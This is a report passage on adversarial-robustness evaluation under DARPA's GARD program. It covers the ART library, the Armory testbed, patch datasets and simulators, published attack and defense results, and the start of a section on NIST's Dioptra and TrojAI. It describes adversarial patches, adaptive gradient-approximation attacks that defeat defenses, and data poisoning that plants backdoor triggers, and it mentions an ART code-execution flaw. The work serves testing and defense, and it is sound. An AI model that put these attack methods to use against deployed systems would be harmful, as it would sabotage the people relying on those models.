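A defense that withstands every attack in ART may still fail against an adaptive attack, so even comparable scores can share the same error. ART is therefore much better at showing that a defense is weak than that it is strong.

ART makes adaptive attacks easier to build. A tester can approximate a gradient, average over randomness or write a new attack on top of the existing ones without first rebuilding the model's code. But ART can approximate gradients automatically only for defenses written in its own format, and a generic approximation may be a poor one. Testers still have to understand why a particular defense works and where it might fail. GARD also tried to teach that skill through a set of deliberately broken defenses, which Google Research built and DARPA released for people to practice on.

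Draper accepted that no defense would be "perfect forever" but hoped that, if developers all used ART's interfaces, a new defense could reach them quickly after a new attack appeared. Attackers can download the same defenses and practice on them. Draper pointed to cryptography, where open scrutiny has improved the technology. The analogy is imperfect because the best cryptographic methods have withstood attack for decades, while many published machine learning defenses have failed within months.

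### ART in 2025 and 2026

ART's development continued after GARD ended but has slowed. Version 1.19 added two evasion attacks and a detector, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists support for newer versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and the removal of two outdated machine-learning frameworks. As of June 2026, the latest release was 1.20.1, from July 7, 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. ART had previously averaged a release about every five weeks. As of the same month, the code had last changed on December 12, 2025, according to OpenTrain.

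People still use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. pepy.tech counted 1.9 million downloads in total and about 27,700 in the latest 30 days, though these include downloads by automated systems that fetch the library each time they test other software. The project's GitHub stars rose from about 2,800 at the end of 2021 to 6,028 in June 2026.

The slower upkeep matters because ART has had a serious security flaw. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a vulnerability, rated 9.8 out of 10, in versions up to 1.20.1. It affects a component that runs robustness tests on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs. The component loads model files without a standard safety restriction, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the tester's computer. This is a particular concern for anyone who tests models from outside suppliers, because those are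 the files they have least reason to trust.

ART offers little for language models. It has been able to wrap models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, since version 1.16, and Baracaldo Angel told VentureBeat that IBM planned to add CLIP, which links images with text. But the release notes for versions 1.19 and 1.20 list no attacks on chatbots or other text generators. This is partly because PGD relies on small changes, and there is no simple way to change a word by a small amount.

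## Armory: how GARD turned a threat into a test others could rerun (2020–2023)

GARD's testbed, Armory, specifies the data, threat model and settings that ART leaves each tester to choose. Two Six Technologies built it under a DARPA contract and released the first stable version in 2020. DARPA promoted it as a platform for repeatable evaluations. An evaluation is repeatable if others who rerun it with the same code, data and attack get the same score, within a stated error.

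### One file for each test

An Armory test starts with a configuration file, a short text file that names each part of the test. Armory's code repository includes this one for CIFAR-10:

| Section of the file | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, in batches of 64 images |
| Model | A basic network, trained for 20 passes through the data before the test |
| Attack | White-box PGD from ART, with a budget of 0.031, steps of 0.007, 20 iterations and one random start |
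| Defense | None |
| Metrics | Accuracy, and the largest change to any pixel |
| Scenario | Image classification |
| System | Which software container to use, and whether to use a graphics processor |

The file avoids two problems with ART's defaults by setting its own budget, just under the standard 8/255, and giving the attack the correct labels.

The tester starts the test with a single command, and the software does the rest:

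1. It checks that the file has the right format and starts a container, which is a package holding an operating system, the machine-learning libraries and Armory itself.
2. Inside the container, it loads the scenario class, which is the code for one type of task. This code loads the data, model, attack and defense.
3. For each batch, it runs the model on the untouched inputs, generates the attacked inputs and runs the model on those.
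4. It calculates the metrics, saves them with a copy of the configuration and removes the container.

Attacks and defenses follow ART's format, so a tester can replace either by editing a single section of the file. Armory can also load models, data and scripts from outside repositories, which lets a team test its own defense without changing the platform.

Armory's *Measurement Overview* explains how the software records results. A probe is a line of code that copies a value during the test, such as the attacked images or the model's predictions. A meter calculates a metric from these values. A central hub connects probes to meters and passes the results to a writer, which saves them.

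Armory's scenarios come with probes for the usual values, but testers can add their own inside a model. For example, if a defense cleans up images before classification, a tester can place a probe right after that step and measure how much of the perturbation is left. Such measurements can help explain why a defense works, which a final accuracy score cannot.

When an attacker wants a particular wrong answer, Armory scores the predictions twice, once against the correct labels and once against the attacker's chosen ones. If an attacker wants a model to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign and the model reads it as a yield sign, both the defense and the attacker have failed, and a single score would show only one of those failures. Armory can also log the processor time that the model and the attack use, one of the practical factors DARPA had wanted to track.

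### What Armory fixes and what can still vary

Armory controls the data tightly. Its repository lists a size and a checksum for each dataset file. The checksum is a value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Armory also prepares each dataset in one standard way that users can't change during a scenario, so any further processing has to take place inside the model. According to Armory's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this standard preparation makes it simpler to measure perturbations and compare defenses. It also sets the pixel scale, which ART leaves to the tester.

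The container does the same job for software, but less completely. Armory's *Docker* describes ready-made containers that users download for each release. Users who download the same container get the same libraries, but those who rebuild it from the recipe may not. The recipe specifies an exact version of TensorFlow but allows any PyTorch older than 1.13 and sets no version for many smaller libraries. Some tests also download outside code when they start. The speech recognition test downloads version 3.0 of its model's code, while the video classification test specifies no version and so gets whatever is current.

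A configuration file is therefore not enough to identify a test. Since Armory 0.15, the file doesn't have to specify a container version. Armory records its own version number in the results, which anyone rerunning the test would need.

Hardware can also vary, because users choose between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, which round numbers slightly differently. Over hundreds of attack steps, these differences can add up and change whether an attack succeeds on a borderline image.

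Randomness is probably a bigger problem. The CIFAR-10 file trains a new network and starts PGD from a random point, but it gives no random seed for either, so a second run may attack a slightly different model from a different starting point. Robust DPatch, one of Armory's patch attacks, puts the patch at a random location unless the tester specifies one, and a patch next to a truck may do far more damage than one in an empty field. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a copy of the project's release notes, shows that Two Six removed some of this variation by no longer shuffling test data and by making the speaker identification model's results deterministic. The poisoning scenarios also set a random seed.

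Armory can record an attack's settings, but it can't show whether other settings would make the attack stronger. Two Six changed Armory's attacks several times during the program. Version 0.14.2 updated the patch attack on simulated street scenes to make it more effective, so defenses tested before the change faced an easier test. Armory also moved from ART 1.2 to ART 1.16 over its lifetime, and ART's own attacks changed between those versions.

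Some changes fixed errors. One poisoning scenario had been giving the attack an untrained model, and one patch attack sometimes failed to cover the whole area meant for the patch. Anyone who reran those tests with the old version would have repeated the errors. Repeatability makes such errors easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that a score is correct.

### The scenarios

GARD held its evaluations in numbered rounds, and in October 2023 Two Six released a version of Armory for the eighth round. For several of the newer datasets, the developers released a development set first and added the test set in a later version. Teams could prepare for the type of test but apparently not for the exact images, which limited how closely they could tune their defenses.

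Armory's *Scenarios* lists the tests by task:

| Task | Data | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, 45 types of scene seen from above | Changes pixels |
| Radar and satellite classification | So2Sat, with 17 types of local climate zone | Changes part of the radar or optical image |
| Speaker identification | LibriSpeech, recordings of audiobooks | Avoids recognition or impersonates someone |
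| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | Causes a wrong transcript |
| Video classification | UCF101, 13,320 clips of 101 human actions | Adds flicker, or changes selected frames, regions or borders |
| Object detection | xView, APRICOT, DAPRICOT, CARLA | Adds a patch |
| Tracking | CARLA | Adds a patch that stays in the scene |
| Poisoning | Traffic signs, CIFAR-10, aerial scenes, spoken commands, everyday photographs | Tampers with training data |

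In all the evasion scenarios, the attacker has time to prepare and does not have to respond while the system is running. Most of these attacks are digital, meaning they change the recorded data directly.

In the speech scenario, the usual metric is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript. One of the attacker's goals is to reverse a sentence's meaning while keeping this rate low. Inserting "not" before "safe" in "the road to the village is safe for the convoy tonight", for example, produces an error rate of only 9%. Armory therefore added a metric for whether the transcript contradicts the original. Some tests also add an echo to the audio, while others assume that it reaches the model unchanged.

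According to an older page of Armory's documentation, a human operator monitors the speaker identification system either passively or not at all. The later description leaves this out. The detail would matter a great deal in operational testing, since an alert operator might catch an error that the model misses.

So2Sat and xView come closest to military imagery. So2Sat pairs images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from reflected radio waves, with optical images of the same place. Armory's model processes four radar channels and ten optical channels separately and combines them at the end. The attacker may change either the radar or the optical data, but not both, so the test shows whether the unaltered data can keep the prediction correct. But the attack edits the radar data directly, so the test doesn't show whether anyone on the ground could produce the same radar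 echo.

xView contains about 78,000 overhead images with 62 classes of object. Armory's *Dataset Licensing* credits it to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. GARD thus used imagery from defense organizations despite its rule against extending the work to military datasets, although xView was already public. Its license allows only noncommercial use, which could be an obstacle for a contractor that wants to run the same test on a product.

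For object detection, the main score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds and labels objects. In the CARLA scenarios, Armory also measures how often the detector misses real objects, how often it mislabels them and how many nonexistent objects it reports per image. Two defenses can have the same mAP even if one misses real tanks and the other reports nonexistent ones, and a commander would respond very differently to those errors.

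### Poisoning scenarios

In Armory's basic poisoning scenario, the attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training examples and giving them a false label. Triggers include a peace sign and a picture of bullet holes for traffic signs, and a car horn and a whistle for spoken commands. The audio tests poison between 0% and 30% of the examples, so testers can see how much tampering it takes for the backdoor to work.

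Flipped labels are easy to spot if anyone checks the data by hand. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and subtly perturbs the images instead. The Witches' Brew method alters training images so that the trained model misclassifies a few test images the attacker chose in advance, and it needs no trigger. The seventh round added ART's four new attacks on object detectors.

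Most of the baseline defenses try to filter out poisoned examples before training. Armory compares them with two artificial filters. The perfect filter removes exactly the poisoned examples, which no real defender could do, and the random filter removes examples at random. A real filter that does no better than the random one is useless, and the perfect filter's results show roughly how much a real filter could still improve.

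Filters can also discard genuine examples that look suspicious because they are unusual, and the model will then do worse on similar cases. Armory therefore measures whether a filter or a model treats typical and unusual members of a class differently.

### APRICOT: photographs of printed patches

A digital attack can set every pixel exactly, but a printed patch has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light, and after the printer and camera have altered its colors. GARD's developers tried three ways to test whether a patch could do so.

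The first dataset, APRICOT, contains more than 1,000 photographs that researchers at MITRE took of printed patches in natural scenes. They designed each patch to make an object detector report an object that wasn't there. The false object is one of ten kinds from COCO, a standard collection of labeled everyday photographs. The patches target the detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet.

These patches existed in the real world, so their physical feasibility isn't in doubt. But because the photographs are fixed, an attacker can't redesign the patches to beat a new defense added to a detector. The defended model therefore faces only a transfer attack, not an adaptive one.

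The configuration file for APRICOT labels the attack white-box. This overstates the attacker's knowledge even for an undefended model, since the file tests Faster R-CNN on patches made for all three detectors. The file also uses the patched photographs as both the ordinary data and the attack, with no pictures of the same scenes without patches. That makes it hard to calculate DFOM, which requires the model's accuracy without an attack.

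### DAPRICOT: green screens and lighting data

MITRE's next dataset, Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT), let attackers change the patch, because its photographs show a green screen where the patch would go. It has 15 scenes and three shapes of screen, each photographed from three distances, three heights and three angles. That allows up to 1,215 combinations, consistent with Armory's total of over 1,000 images.

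A test works like this:

1. The attack designs a patch for the model under test, which can include its defense.
2. The software fits the patch to the green screen in the photograph.
3. It adjusts the patch's colors using data about the natural light in the scene.
4. The detector examines the finished picture, and Armory checks whether it reports the object that the attacker chose.

Software adds the patch to a photograph of a real scene, so Armory's documentation calls such attacks "physical-like". This method lets researchers test many more patches than they could print and photograph, and it makes adaptive attacks possible. It is also less realistic, because the software may not reproduce creases, glare or a printer's limited range of colors, so a patch that works in DAPRICOT might fail on an actual wall.

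DARPA's public description of APRICOT mixes it up with DAPRICOT. DARPA credited APRICOT with letting users "project things in 3D" to replicate physical attacks, which fits DAPRICOT's green screens much better than APRICOT's finished photographs.

### CARLA: patches in a driving simulator

From 2021, GARD also used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The developers put green screens into simulated city scenes and saved the lighting data so software could insert patches as it did in DAPRICOT. A simulator can provide video, depth measurements and views from above without anyone staging the scenes. Its labels should also be exact, though the developers still had to correct annotation problems in the first version of the data.

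The first CARLA scenarios covered object detection from street level and tracking of a single pedestrian on video. Later versions added detection from overhead, closer to a drone's view, and tracking of several pedestrians at once.

Some detection tests combine a color image with a depth image, which shows how far away each point is, and the attacker changes both. Changing both is harder in reality than changing color alone, because a flat print barely changes the distance to a surface. An attacker would have to build a shaped object or interfere with the depth sensor.

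For video, the attacker must use the same patch in every frame, which rules out an unrealistic attack in which the pattern changes 30 times a second. The software adjusts the patch's apparent shape and position as the camera moves. The single-pedestrian development set has only 20 videos, so each one accounts for 5% of the average score, and one unusual clip can shift the result noticeably.

Tracking several people requires a more complex score, because a tracker can detect two pedestrians in every frame but confuse them when they cross paths. Armory uses HOTA, which combines a score for detecting people with one for following each person correctly, called association. HOTA multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a detection score of 0.64 and an association score of 0.36 give √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. This is calculated at several standards for how closely the predicted boxes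 must match the real ones, and the final figure is the average. Armory reports all three numbers, so testers can see which ability the patch damaged.

Armory has two main patch attacks for CARLA, Adversarial Patch and Robust DPatch. Unlike Robust DPatch, Adversarial Patch includes in its gradient calculation the steps that fit and recolor the patch, so it can account for their effects. In the multi-pedestrian scenario, the developers reported results against the baseline defense, which compresses each frame as a JPEG image, only for Robust DPatch. They reported none for Adversarial Patch because their version of the defense did not provide gradients. The usual solution is to approximate the missing gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018.

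### The public release of December 2021

DARPA announced on December 21, 2021 that Armory, ART, APRICOT and training materials were available through a single public website. Armory had already been through many versions, so the announcement was mainly an effort to find users outside the program. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, said that trust in a system often depends on knowing that "a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data" has tested it.

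Google Research's Self-Study repository was meant to help researchers learn to test defenses by attacking them. DARPA had noticed that researchers often expected a defense to work against many attacks, only to find that it failed after minor changes. The repository contains defenses that DARPA called "test dummies", each of which uses a common idea for protecting a model and has a known flaw. Users study a defense, work out why it should fail and try to break it. If their attack fails, they know that the attack is at fault because the defense is known to be flawed.

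Armory's tutorials on adaptive attacks show how to write a custom attack, replace a model's loss gradient, and design an attack on one model before testing it on another. They partly fill the gap that DARPA's solicitation left on such attacks.

Draper saw ART as a tool for developers and Armory as a tool for testers. He told the Open Source Initiative that most large projects have a test and evaluation group, and that Armory should let such a group check how vulnerable a system is, whether its own organization built the system or bought it. The Pentagon has much the same need when it buys AI. But the group would still have to supply its own data and threat model.

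Armory's original form did not suit that job well. Its containers and configuration files worked for a research program whose teams all ran the same tests, but they were awkward to fit into other software. Two Six eventually reserved this version for GARD's own teams. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a copy of the project's front page, directs everyone else to armory-library, a more flexible successor.

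## What GARD's evaluations found, and how repeatable the numbers are (2020–2024)

Armory's developers published results for many of its scenarios, and these are the main public record of GARD's evaluations. They cover ordinary models, with and without a simple baseline defense such as image compression, but not the defenses that GARD's teams invented. The evidence on those defenses comes from the teams' own papers.

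### Patches against object detectors

In the CARLA driving simulator's overhead scenario, a detector looks down on a city. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports that an Adversarial Patch in each scene cut the detector's mAP on 20 images from 0.65 to 0.05. With the patch, the detector missed 80% of the real objects, up from 29%, and reported 56 nonexistent objects per image, up from 3. On a separate test set of 15 images, mAP fell from 0.60 to 0.04.

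A drop that large is convincing even with 20 images, but its size depends on the attack. Robust DPatch, Armory's other patch attack, lowered mAP only to 0.43 on the same images, although it ran for twice as many steps.

The developers later retuned Adversarial Patch to use half as many steps and a much larger step size. In Armory's results for version 0.18.1, apparently for the same scenario, the attack lowered mAP from 0.78 to 0.01 on 20 images. On one test set of 25 images, mAP fell from 0.74 to zero, and the detector found none of the real objects and reported 100 false ones per image. A variant aimed specifically at creating false objects lowered mAP much less, to 0.44 on the 20 images. Testing the same undefended model with only Robust DPatch would have given an mAP of 0.69.

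The detector was more robust on street-level images. On 20 test images, its mAP fell from 0.79 to 0.38 under Adversarial Patch and to 0.72 under Robust DPatch.

### Compression often made things worse

For most of these tests, the baseline defense was compression, which is meant to remove the perturbation by discarding fine detail. The table gives results with and without the defense. The tracking figures come from Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*. DFOM is the share of the lost score that the defense restored, calculated here from the published figures.

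| Test | Attack | No attack | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, with compression | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead detection, 20 images (mAP) | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.1 |
| Street-level detection, 20 images (mAP) | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −1.1 |
| Tracking several pedestrians, 20 videos (HOTA) | Robust DPatch | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.0 |
| Tracking one pedestrian, 20 videos (overlap) | Adversarial texture | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

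A negative DFOM means the model did worse under attack with the defense than without it. In the test with several pedestrians, compression lowered the tracker's score more than the patch did. The compressed tracker scored 0.42 with no attack, while the ordinary tracker scored 0.48 under attack.

The HOTA score also shows which part of tracking an attack affected most. Adversarial Patch, the stronger attack, cut the undefended tracker's detection score from 0.49 to 0.18 but its association score only from 0.62 to 0.57. The tracker missed many more people but seldom confused the ones it still detected. In the one-pedestrian test, "overlap" is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, so at 0.15 the tracker had mostly lost its target.

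The table has no row for Adversarial Patch because the developers could not run it against the JPEG defense, which they call "not fully differentiable". The defense was therefore never tested against the strongest attack in those tests. The gap matters because it comes from the same gradient masking that misled researchers in 2018.

A GARD-funded study suggests what the missing figures would have been. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested JPEG compression as a defense on 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with a 100-by-100-pixel adversarial patch placed in each. The undefended detector's mAP was 49.0% on clean images and 14.4% under attack. With compression, mAP under attack was 37.2% when the attacker ignored the defense, but 18.0% when the attacker computed gradients as if compression left the image unchanged. The DFOM of compression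 was 0.66 against the first attack and 0.10 against the second.

Armory's own tests on DAPRICOT, the dataset of photographs with green screens, had similar results. In its *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the Masked PGD attack made the detector report the attacker's chosen object in 99 of 100 test examples, with or without compression.

### One defense, two verdicts

The detectors that combined color with depth had a better defense, and they show most clearly how much a score depends on the attack. On 20 street-level test images, the undefended detector's mAP was 0.90 with no attack. Armory lists the following results:

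| Attack | Undefended | Defended | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPatch | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.09 = 0.89 |
| Adversarial Patch | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.07 / 0.40 = 0.18 |

The model, images and defense are the same in both rows. A DFOM of 0.89 would beat GARD's phase 2 target of 0.7, but a DFOM of 0.18 would miss even the phase 1 target of 0.3.

The 0.89 is also less precise than it looks. Armory rounds mAP to two decimal places, so each of the three figures could be off by 0.005. Rounding has little effect on the DFOM for Adversarial Patch, which must lie between 0.15 and 0.20, because that attack lowers mAP by 0.40. The attack behind the 0.89 lowers mAP by only 0.09, so the true DFOM could be anywhere from 0.78 to 1.00.

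The defense was probably the color-and-depth detector labeled "robust fusion" in the Armory repository, though the results table doesn't confirm this. Armory's documentation lists JPEG compression as the baseline for the scenario, but the developers ran Adversarial Patch against this defended model, which they said they could not do with JPEG compression.

The method probably comes from *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. It trains a model to compare its inputs, detect which one is inconsistent with the others, and let through only information from the untouched ones. Reported gains on object detection ranged from 19.7% to 48.2%. But the method assumes that the attacker changes only one input. Armory's attacks change both color and depth, which may be why the defense did so poorly against the stronger attack.

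The defense did worse in later tests. In Armory's version 0.18.1 results on a set of 25 images, Adversarial Patch cut the undefended color-and-depth detector's mAP from 0.78 to 0.20 and left the defended one at 0.05, for a DFOM of −0.26. Robust DPatch only lowered the undefended detector's mAP from 0.78 to 0.77, and the defended one scored 0.81, which gives a DFOM of 4. That number is meaningless because the defended detector was better on these images with or without this attack, and DFOM divides its advantage of 0.04 by an attack effect of 0.01. Testers should calculate DFOM only when the attack substantially damages the undefended model.

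This defense's results did not hold up across two attacks, although DARPA promoted Armory in 2021 as a way to ensure that defenses deliver "repeatable results across a range of attacks".

### Speech and poisoned data

The speech tests used more examples, usually 100 and sometimes 1,000. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* tested DeepSpeech 2, an older speech recognition model, which got 10% of words wrong on untouched recordings. The budget here is a signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 decibels, the speech is 100 times as powerful as the added noise, and at 40 decibels, 10,000 times.

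At 20 decibels, PGD raised the word error rate to 46% on 100 clips, and adding MP3 compression as a defense increased it to 53%. Kenansville, an attack that needs no gradients, raised the rate to 27% on 1,000 clips, and compression again increased it, to 36%.

It did better when the attacker tried to reverse a sentence's meaning. This table shows how many of 100 transcripts still had the original meaning:

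| Budget | No attack | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, with compression | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 decibels (faintest noise) | 95 | 43 | 66 | 0.44 |
| 30 decibels | 95 | 4 | 19 | 0.16 |
| 20 decibels (loudest noise) | 95 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |

Compression helped against very faint noise but not against louder noise, so any single DFOM for this defense would mostly reflect the noise level the tester chose.

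The results also depend on how many steps the attack runs. One attack tries to make the model output a chosen phrase while keeping the added noise inaudible. Its reported error rate was 63% after 100 steps in the attack's first stage, 20% after 200 and 11% after 400. Because the rate falls as the attack runs longer, it almost certainly measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's phrase. If so, a tester who stopped after 100 steps would have concluded that the model mostly resisted an attack that nearly always works after 400.

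Poisoning results vary just as much, but with the victim's choice of network. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, compared attacks on CIFAR-10 under common rules. One was Witches' Brew, the triggerless attack that Armory also offers. When the victim trained a standard image classifier from scratch, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on a ResNet-18, 25% on a MobileNetV2 and 8% on a VGG11.

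The attacker's knowledge made an even larger difference for another method, Bullseye Polytope. It succeeded 85% of the time when the victim adapted an existing network that the attacker knew, but only 8.5% of the time when the attacker didn't know the network. When the victim trained from scratch, its average success rate was 2.3%. Because the same attack can appear very effective or nearly harmless depending on the setup, a report of a poisoning result needs to describe the training procedure as precisely as the attack.

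### What 20 examples can show

Many of Armory's tests on simulated scenes have only 15 to 31 examples. If an attack succeeds in 10 of 20 independent trials, the observed success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. If the true rate were 27%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 10 or more successes, and if it were 73%, a 2.5% chance of 10 or fewer. The interval narrows to about 40% to 60% with 50 successes in 100 trials, and to about 47% to 53% with 500 in 1,000.

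Where Armory counted successes, this is enough to separate the solid results from the doubtful ones. At 40 decibels, the gap between 43 and 66 intact transcripts out of 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance. On DAPRICOT, Robust DPatch succeeded in 56% of 100 examples without compression and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be noise.

The calculation doesn't carry over directly to mAP, because one image can contain many objects and the score combines them all. A tester would instead draw 20 images at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, recalculate mAP, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. This requires the detector's output for each image, but the published tables give only overall scores, without error ranges or repeated runs.

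A rough check of repeatability is possible because the developers ran the same attacks on two sets of street-level images. For the color-and-depth detector under Adversarial Patch, the DFOM was 0.18 on the 20 test images. On the 31 development images, mAP was 0.87 with no attack, 0.66 under attack and 0.76 under attack with the defense, which gives a DFOM of 0.48. The defense therefore meets the phase 1 target on the development images but not on the test images. The two runs used slightly different versions of Armory, but chance and differences between the scenes are more likely causes.

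In other respects, Armory's results are unusually easy to rerun. Each table lists the software version, the main attack settings and the number of examples, and links to the configuration files. Most 2018 defenses came with far less. A careful outsider should be able to reproduce a drop from 0.65 to 0.05, but should not expect to reproduce a difference of a few hundredths between two defenses, which is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

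### Segment and Complete

The best-documented defense from a GARD team is Segment and Complete, by Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland. It finds patches and blacks them out before the detector sees the image:

1. A small network, the segmenter, marks every pixel that it thinks belongs to a patch.
2. An algorithm looks for squares that nearly match the marked area, and covers all of them completely.
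3. An unmodified object detector examines the masked image.

The shape-completion step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch only if the patch has one of the expected sizes and shapes and the segmenter stays within an allowed error. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and an allowed error of 20%, the segmenter can be wrong about up to 2,000 pixels. An attacker will therefore try to push the segmenter past that limit, so Liu and colleagues trained it on patches designed to fool it.

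They tested the defense on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, three times with patches in different random places. These are their results for patches of 100 by 100 pixels, with attacks adapted to each defense:

| mAP | COCO | xView (overhead images) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 49.0% | 27.2% |
| Undefended | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| JPEG compression | 18.0% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial training | 18.6% | 7.2% |
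| Segment and Complete | 44.0% | 22.1% |

The defense didn't lower mAP on clean images, whereas adversarial training lowered it by almost nine points on COCO. Most of the defense's benefit came from training the segmenter against attacks, which raised mAP on COCO to 40.5%, from 18.7% with a segmenter trained only on ready-made patches. Shape completion added the rest of the gain.

On COCO, these figures imply a DFOM of 0.86 and a DIBD of about 7, where DIBD is the defense's gain divided by the baseline's (here, adversarial training). On xView, the DFOM is 0.77 and the DIBD about 9. Segment and Complete would beat both of GARD's phase 2 targets for images. It would also beat the phase 3 DIBD target of 3 but miss the DFOM target of 0.95.

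The DIBD is so high because the baselines barely worked. Liu and colleagues ran only ten rounds of adversarial training because each round took 32 hours on ten graphics processors for COCO. DIBD can also rise when a defense does worse. With compression as the baseline, the DIBD on COCO is only 1.3 under attacks that ignore the defenses. Under adaptive attacks it rises to 8 because the baseline's performance collapsed, even though Segment and Complete also did slightly worse.

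There is much less evidence from real patches. On 138 photographs from APRICOT, the defense cut the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The photographs show only six different patches, which had been designed using other detectors and usually failed even without a defense.

As in 2018, the people who invented the defense also designed the attacks on it. They tested it more thoroughly than most, and say they used the strongest adaptive attack they could find. They also tried other patch shapes and two attack methods not used in training, and mAP on COCO stayed above 40% under both methods. But the segmenter looks for areas that resemble a patch, so protection weakened as patches became fainter, and an attacker could bypass the defense with a faint patch that still fools the detector.

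Outsiders can attack other GARD defenses without rebuilding them, which makes a fair retest possible. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech released the code and model weights for their submissions, along with the tools they used to collect data in CARLA.

### Rendering the patch instead of pasting it

A GARD-funded team based mainly at Intel later examined how realistic the simulated patches were. GARD's software had pasted the patches into images the simulator had already drawn. The team instead put the patch into the simulated city itself, so that the simulator drew it with the same lighting, weather and obstructions as everything else (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*).

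The team followed the setup of GARD's seventh evaluation and attacked a detector distributed with Armory. The test was hard to repeat because the released images lacked the data needed to redraw them in the simulator. The team had to recreate all 20 scenes, and the copies were evidently not equivalent to the originals. With no attack, the detector scored about 45% on the recreated scenes, while Armory reported an mAP of 0.78 on what appear to be the original images.

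The attack settings matched those of Armory's retuned Adversarial Patch. Scores are average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half:

| Patch in the scene | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary city artwork | 43.29% |
| Attack that ignores rendering | 38.73% |
| Attack that accounts for rendering, changes up to 2/255 | 33.20% |
| Same, changes up to 4/255 | 17.12% |
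| Same, changes up to 8/255 | 4.22% |
| Same, no limit on changes | 0.00% |

One attack reduced the detector's score almost to zero when its patch was pasted in digitally, but lowered it by less than five points when the simulator rendered the patch. An attacker who took the rendering into account reduced the score to zero, and almost to zero with changes too small for a person to notice. Without these later results, GARD's digital tests would seem to have greatly exaggerated the threat.

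The improved attack reuses the trick from 2018. At each step, the attacker renders the scene in the simulator and runs the detector on the rendered image. The simulator gives no gradients, so the attacker works out how to change the patch by assuming that the simulator only tilts and stretches a flat picture. This gradient is approximate, but it usually points in the right direction.

Xu and colleagues also tried this with printed images, using an office laser printer and a phone camera. An ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 fooled a classifier on all six digital test images, but the classifier got three right when the images were printed. When the attack used a photograph of a fresh printout at every step, the classifier got none right. With only six images, its true accuracy under this attack could be as high as 46%.

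These attacks assume a great deal of access. The attacker optimizes the patch for one scene from one viewpoint and can revise it hundreds of times while observing the detector's output. An enemy painting a truck would have to prepare for unknown distances, angles and weather. Xu and colleagues leave such changes in conditions for future work, though earlier attacks have handled them by averaging over many random examples.

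The faint patches are the more worrying result for defenders because many defenses, including Segment and Complete, look for something that resembles a patch, and street art altered by 8/255 doesn't resemble one. Xu and colleagues didn't test any defenses, but they called for others to retest existing ones against attacks like theirs.

The problem extends beyond GARD. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) warned that digital tests of patches can mislead because they ignore many real-world factors. They built a benchmark that fits each patch to a road sign's position, angle and lighting. GARD's software already made some of these adjustments, but the Intel results show that they were not enough.

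### Did GARD meet its targets?

There appears to be no public account of how any team scored on DFOM or DIBD against the program's targets. The scores should exist, because the solicitation scheduled reviews about twice a year and required the testbed team to deliver its test results for the defenses. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether GARD met its own definition of success.

The public results suggest that some of the targets were unusable. DARPA had suggested the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as an example baseline, but Armory mostly used compression. When a model performs worse with compression than with no defense, the denominator of DIBD is negative, so worse defenses score higher. In the street-level color test, mAP under attack was 0.72 with no defense and 0.64 with compression. A new defense that raised mAP to 0.78 would have a DIBD of −0.75 and fail phase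 1, while one that lowered it to 0.60 would have a DIBD of 1.5 and pass.

The same thing happens with speech under PGD, where DARPA wanted a DIBD above 100 by the end of the program. In the video test with one pedestrian, the baseline did help slightly, but even a perfect defense would have a DIBD of only about 19, again far below 100. The DFOM targets made more sense, as long as the attack was strong. Segment and Complete shows that a team could get fairly close to the final DFOM target for images, at least in its own tests and against conspicuous patches.

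GARD's first objective, a theory of what makes models defensible, had no numerical target. Bruce Draper, the program's manager, told the Open Source Initiative in 2023 that defenses and evaluation were improving but that "the practice is ahead of the theory". He said there was "still a long way to go", and that defenders of AI had no equivalent to cryptographers' ability to relate the length of a key to the security it provides.

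## NIST's testbeds: the open Dioptra platform and the sealed TrojAI tests (2019–2026)

While DARPA was funding Armory, the US standards agency NIST was building its own testbed, Dioptra, which is free, open-source software for running attacks on a model and tracking the results. Outsiders can check an open test, but they can also prepare for it. NIST also ran the tests for TrojAI, an intelligence agency's research program on backdoors, but kept that test data hidden on its own server.

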